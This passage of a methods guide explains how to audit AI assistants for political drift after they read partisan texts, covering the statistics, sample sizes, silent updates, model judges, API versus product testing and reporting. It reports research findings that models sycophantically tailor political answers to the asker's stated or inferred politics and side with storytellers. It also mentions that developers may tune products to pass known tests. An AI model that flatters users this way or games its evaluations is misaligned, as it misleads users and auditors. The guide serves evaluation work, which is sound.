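Suppose 40% of answers are on the right after unrelated reading, 48% after the right-wing text and 37% after the left-wing text. The net shifts are +8 and −3 points. Their sum is the asymmetry:

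A = N(right text) + N(left text) = 8 − 3 = +5

An assistant that moved equally far in both directions would score zero. This one moved further for the right-wing text.

The auditor should report the asymmetry in both points and odds. If only 5% of answers were right-wing after unrelated reading, the same two shifts would multiply the odds of a right-wing answer by 2.8 and divide them by 2.6, which is nearly symmetrical.

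The flip rate needs a correction for random variation. The auditor runs the unrelated arm twice, finds the share of answers that differ between the runs, and subtracts that share from the flip rate between the partisan and unrelated arms.

Memory calls for a similar subtraction. With two answers for each memory setting, as in the Princeton audit by CITP, the auditor can calculate

M = average gap between answers in different settings − average gap between answers in the same setting

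Suppose the two answers with memory score 1 and 2 for slant, and the two without it both score 0. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 2, an average of 1.5. The gap between the two answers with memory is 1, and the gap between the two without it is 0, an average of 0.5. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a memory effect of 1.0.

M measures only the size of a gap, so it shows how much memory affects the answers but not in which direction. To find the direction, the auditor subtracts the average score without memory from the average score with it, and reverses the sign for users on the left. A positive result means that memory moved the answers towards the user's own side.

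### How many answers are enough

Small shifts need large samples. For a difference of *d* between two arms, the number of independent answers in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the share of right-wing answers. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift that really exists. For a 3-point shift near 50%, n is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or about 4,400 answers per arm and 22,000 for all five. A 10-point shift needs only about 400 per arm. Slant scores follow a similar formula, and detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 answers per arm.

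Measuring the asymmetry as precisely as a net shift takes three times as many answers, because the unrelated arm enters the sum twice. With 4,400 answers per arm, an asymmetry of +5 has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the true figure could be between about 1 and 9.

These numbers assume independent answers, but 88 answers to each of 50 questions are not independent. A text may move the answers about rent control by 30 points and leave those about the death penalty alone, and asking about rent control again adds nothing about other subjects. If the true shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of τ, and the auditor asks each question *k* times per arm, the number of questions needed is about

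Q = 7.84 × (τ² + 2p(1 − p)/k) / d²

The table uses this formula for a 3-point shift, with *p* at 50% and τ at 15 points.

| Times each question is asked per arm | Questions needed | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,070 | 5,300 |
| 20 | 410 | 8,300 |
| 100 | 240 | 24,000 |

An auditor needs at least about 200 questions to support a general claim about a 3-point shift, however often each one is repeated. Adding questions is a better use of money than adding repeats. An auditor who only wants to know whether an assistant drifts on one published list of 50 questions can ignore τ, and 88 repeats of each question are enough. The same problem applies to the texts, since even 10,000 answers about one pamphlet can't show whether the assistant drifts after reading others.

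Wang and colleagues resampled whole test items to calculate the uncertainty in how consistently the models answered. A drift audit can resample whole questions and texts in the same way.

### Clearing the context

After the main test, the auditor asks the questions three more times: in the same conversation after about 20 messages on another subject, in a new conversation with memory off, and in a new conversation with memory on.

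The first of these tests shows whether the drift fades while the text is still in the context. In a new conversation with memory off, the answers should match the no-text arm. If they don't, a few no-text conversations run at the same time will show whether the product has changed since the main test. Any further difference that appears with memory on shows what the assistant kept from the text.

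The audit itself can fill an account's memory with political questions. Fresh accounts or temporary chats prevent this for every test except the last. That test requires an account whose only history is the partisan reading.

### After an update

An audit describes a product on particular dates, so the auditor should repeat it after every update, but it is hard to know when an update has happened. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents of nine AI companies. None of the seven with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version of the model the chatbot used. Even in the API, a model can change while its name stays the same. The name "deepseek-chat" pointed to a succession of models over 19 months.

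Vasilyev questioned the chatbots daily and found three changes in the services behind them within a month. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it gave presidential actions a score of zero about twice as often. After a change that users saw mainly as a renamed option, Mistral's scores became milder and its stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. In the week before Claude Opus 5.5's release, Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores on five days, and nothing in the interface explained why. Vasilyev chose those five days after seeing the data, but comparing all the days before the release with all the days after it also showed a difference.

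A short daily test can catch changes like these and signal when to repeat the full audit. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes a simple statistic:

D = share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering or refusing, so D would show that an assistant had stopped refusing to discuss gun control. Auditors need the position and slant scores to detect a change from one political answer to another, because D would miss it. *RADE* recommends using both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. Auditors can compare versions on the fixed set and use the fresh set to check whether an improvement extends beyond questions the developer has already seen.

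Some answers should change as events change the facts. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) studied 12 models, including some without web access. They separated questions whose answers might depend on the news from those whose answers should stay the same. If a model that can't search the web changes its answers to the stable questions, the model or its settings have probably changed.

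Each round of the audit needs its own control group, in which the assistant reads unrelated text. Suppose an update raises the share of right-wing answers from 40% to 45% after unrelated text, and from 48% to 53% after right-wing text. The baseline has risen by 5 points, but the drift, which is the difference between the two conditions, is still 8 points.

A repeat audit also needs to measure position, action and slant, even if only one was a problem before. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) cites a study of ride-hailing companies that had changed what drivers could see about a passenger. Drivers no longer discriminated when they received a request, as they had in earlier research, but they now did so by cancelling after they accepted. In the same way, an assistant that has stopped stating political positions could still slant its choice of facts.

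### Can a model judge the answers?

Nobody can read 22,000 answers closely, so most audits use another model as judge. The judge should not see what the assistant had read or know which arm an answer came from. It should also come from a company whose products are not under test. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used Claude as its main judge and tested no Anthropic models. It also required quotations to support each score, rescored everything with a second judge, and found that hiding the countries' names made little difference to the scores.

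Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. *PoliticsBench* used three judges with different political leanings, and their agreement was between 0.84 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Yet on average they scored a deliberately balanced answer 15.5 points to the left of centre, on a scale where a clearly left-wing answer scored about 50. If an error like this is the same in both arms of an audit, it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other, but it still affects any claim that the assistant is neutral.

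Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the majority vote is right only 82% of the time.

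Stronger judges are less biased, but they still have some bias. In the same study, one of the stronger models changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Repeating the test in the same order would not reveal this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges with very consistent verdicts often had a severe bias towards answers in one position. The two studies' findings conflict on whether judges still favour longer answers, so an audit should check for that too, particularly if the assistant writes more after reading.

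The best safeguard is a sample that people have scored. For *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotypes, two researchers independently labelled 150 answers and compared their labels with the judge's. They then ran 200 answers through the judge a second time, and it changed 6% of its stereotype labels, mostly in borderline cases. A political audit should recruit scorers from both left and right and report their disagreements, since people don't always agree about slant either.

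### When the model infers who is asking

Researchers usually ask a model political questions without introducing themselves, but the model may still infer what sort of person is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether this inference affects the results. They gave six models the 500 most partisan questions from a set of Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. After the words "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the range fell to between 14% and 43%. The same introduction from a "progressive Democrat" raised it to between 85% and 93%.

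Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time when the questioner gave no introduction, compared with 87% when the questioner was introduced as a progressive Democrat and 19% when introduced as a conservative Republican. When asked to describe the questioner, the models said a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their responses. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard political tests partly measure sycophancy towards an auditor whom the model takes to be liberal.

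The experiment shows that the asker's stated politics almost certainly affect the models' answers. There is weaker evidence that much of the models' left-wing lean comes from what they infer about the auditor. In a smaller test, describing the asker as an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers right by less than a tenth as much as describing them as a conservative Republican, and describing them as a student made no difference. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, which they see as a sign that the models were accommodating the asker. But models that all ended up in roughly the same place would show that pattern whatever the cause, including if they had read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction about how to answer.

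In a drift audit, the user is the same in every arm, so any constant inference the model makes about the user's politics cancels out. But a partisan text can change that inference. To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the user, the auditor can vary them independently, with simulated users who mention conservative opinions, liberal opinions or none before sharing the text. If a left-wing text still moves the answers left for a user who has sounded conservative, the model is doing more than adapting to the user. This design requires a larger sample, because the audit needs enough answers for each kind of user.

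### The API and the product

Running the whole audit through the API is fast and easy to automate, but isn't enough because an assistant can score differently on its website. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the websites, using seven versions of the products and nine standard tests. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the API ranking of the seven versions only partly matched the website ranking.

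The sycophancy test, the one closest to political drift, showed one of the largest gaps between the website and the API. The model reads two versions of a personal dispute that reverse who is in the wrong, and the test measures how often it takes the storyteller's side in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. Adding approximate copies of the websites' system prompts to the API barely reduced the average gap across the tests, from 6.5 points to 6.4. None of the tests involved partisan reading, and Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the websites and the API ran exactly the same models.

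An auditor can't use a fixed correction to convert API scores into product scores, because the difference between them doesn't always go the same way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026), a study of how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial users, found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat product, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat product. The study also compared its API results for GPT-5 with an earlier test of the same endpoint. In August 2025 the endpoint had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

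A practical compromise is to use the API to find which questions and texts produce drift, then test the largest effects in the product itself. Confirming a 10-point shift takes about 2,000 answers across the five arms. At the limit Wang and colleagues set themselves, 150 queries every three hours, collecting those answers takes about 40 hours, compared with 18 days for the full 22,000.

### Who can run the audit

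| Method | What it tests | Cost | Privacy | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | The model under controlled conditions | Low per answer | No personal data | Almost anyone, within the terms of use |
| Scripted accounts | The product with little or no history | Slow because of usage limits | No personal data | Researchers, if the terms allow automation |
| AI agents posing as users | The product with a history the auditor designed | Many accounts over weeks | No real user's history, but fake users on a live service | Teams with legal and ethical advice |
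| Volunteers' own accounts | The product with real memories | Recruitment and consent | Answers may reveal personal details | Universities and newsrooms with safeguards |
| Developers' logs | What people actually read and ask | Low for the developer | Private conversations | The developer, or an auditor it admits |

The API is the cheapest method per answer, but a large audit is still expensive. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, to ask more than 12,000 questions almost daily for about four months. They left out chat products because of usage limits and because they would have needed new accounts every day to keep one day's questions from affecting the next day's answers.

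Scripted accounts don't have to be expensive. Vasilyev, an independent researcher, collected 16,500 judgments in 600 runs through ordinary chat interfaces, although he put many items in one prompt. Long conversations take more work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which covered 56 conversations, research assistants copied messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded each reply as it came.

The best large example of agents posing as users comes from a social network. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 presidential election. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, and decided which posts to like and whom to follow. Accounts with the same persona had the same instructions but could differ in the age, gender or location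 that X saw. This let the researchers measure

Δ = average outcome with one profile − average outcome with another, for the same persona

Real users can't provide this comparison, since a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old differ in much more than the age on their profiles. For a chatbot, agents could spend weeks building up a conservative or liberal history before the audit begins, and the auditor would know everything in it. But the history would reflect a model's idea of a conservative, which may be cruder than a real conservative. On X, changing a profile detail had little effect on average but shifted content in different directions for different personas, so results for each type of user matter as much as the overall average.

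This method also puts fake users on a live service. Morosini and colleagues obtained an exemption from their ethics board, worked with a law clinic and barred the agents from posting anything. Agents that only talk to a chatbot would disturb other people less, but they might still break the company's terms of use.

Volunteers can provide years of real conversations, which agents can't, but they give up some privacy. CITP let participants read every answer and hide any part of it before sharing, and ran software that removed sensitive details. People willing to install a researcher's browser extension may not be typical users, and an audit that runs partisan documents through their accounts could leave traces in the accounts' memory.

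Developers could use their logs to measure how often people give an assistant partisan material, which outsiders can't do. They could also rerun real conversations without the partisan document, which is the most direct test of drift in ordinary use. But outsiders would have to trust the result unless the developer gave an independent auditor access, and users may not want anyone rerunning their political conversations.

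Contracts can prevent outside audits. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either restricted performance testing in their terms of use or banned competing uses in language broad enough to discourage testing. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. The simplest improvement would be for developers to offer researchers an interface that behaves exactly like the consumer product and lets them switch memory and search on and off.

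### When to act and what to publish

The auditor should decide what counts as a problem before seeing any answers. Timoneda registered his plan in advance, including a neutral range of 4 to 6 on the abortion scale. For drift, a limit of 5 points on the net shift for questions about values might be a reasonable starting point. That limit is a judgment about how much drift is tolerable, and users and developers may disagree about it.

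With 4,400 independent answers per arm, the 95% margin of error on a net shift is about 2.1 points. This gives three possible results:

- A shift of +8 has a range of about 6 to 10. All of it is over the limit, so the developer should find the cause and fix it.
- A shift of +4 has a range of about 2 to 6. The audit needs more answers before anyone can say whether the assistant meets the limit.
- A shift of +1 has a range of about −1 to +3. The assistant meets the limit on these questions and texts.

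An assistant passes only if the whole uncertainty range for its drift lies within the limit. A finding of "no significant drift" is not enough, because a small audit can miss a large shift.

Some results call for action whatever the average shift is. If a developer promises that its assistant won't take sides on abortion, and the assistant starts taking sides after a web search, the developer has broken its promise even if the assistant's answers divide evenly between left and right. On questions of fact, the auditor has to check the evidence in the text the assistant read before calling a shift in its answers a fault.

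Changes to the product should trigger action too. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that a company should log any change to components such as system prompts or search, update its public documents when behaviour moves past a set threshold, and repeat its full evaluation after a large change in abilities or refusals. The thresholds they give are only illustrations. They also warn that companies may learn to pass a known test while behaviour changes elsewhere, so it helps to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

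The published report should include the texts, the prompts, the public questions and every raw answer, including refusals. It should also give the dates, the product and subscription plan, the memory and search settings, the judge's instructions and the results of the human check. It should report results from all five arms, even if they are unremarkable, and include the unadjusted shifts, because adjustment can make a small change look large. *From Leniency to Suspicion* at first rescaled its results to allow for the model's general improvement and got an effect of 0.069, where the raw change was only 0.011.
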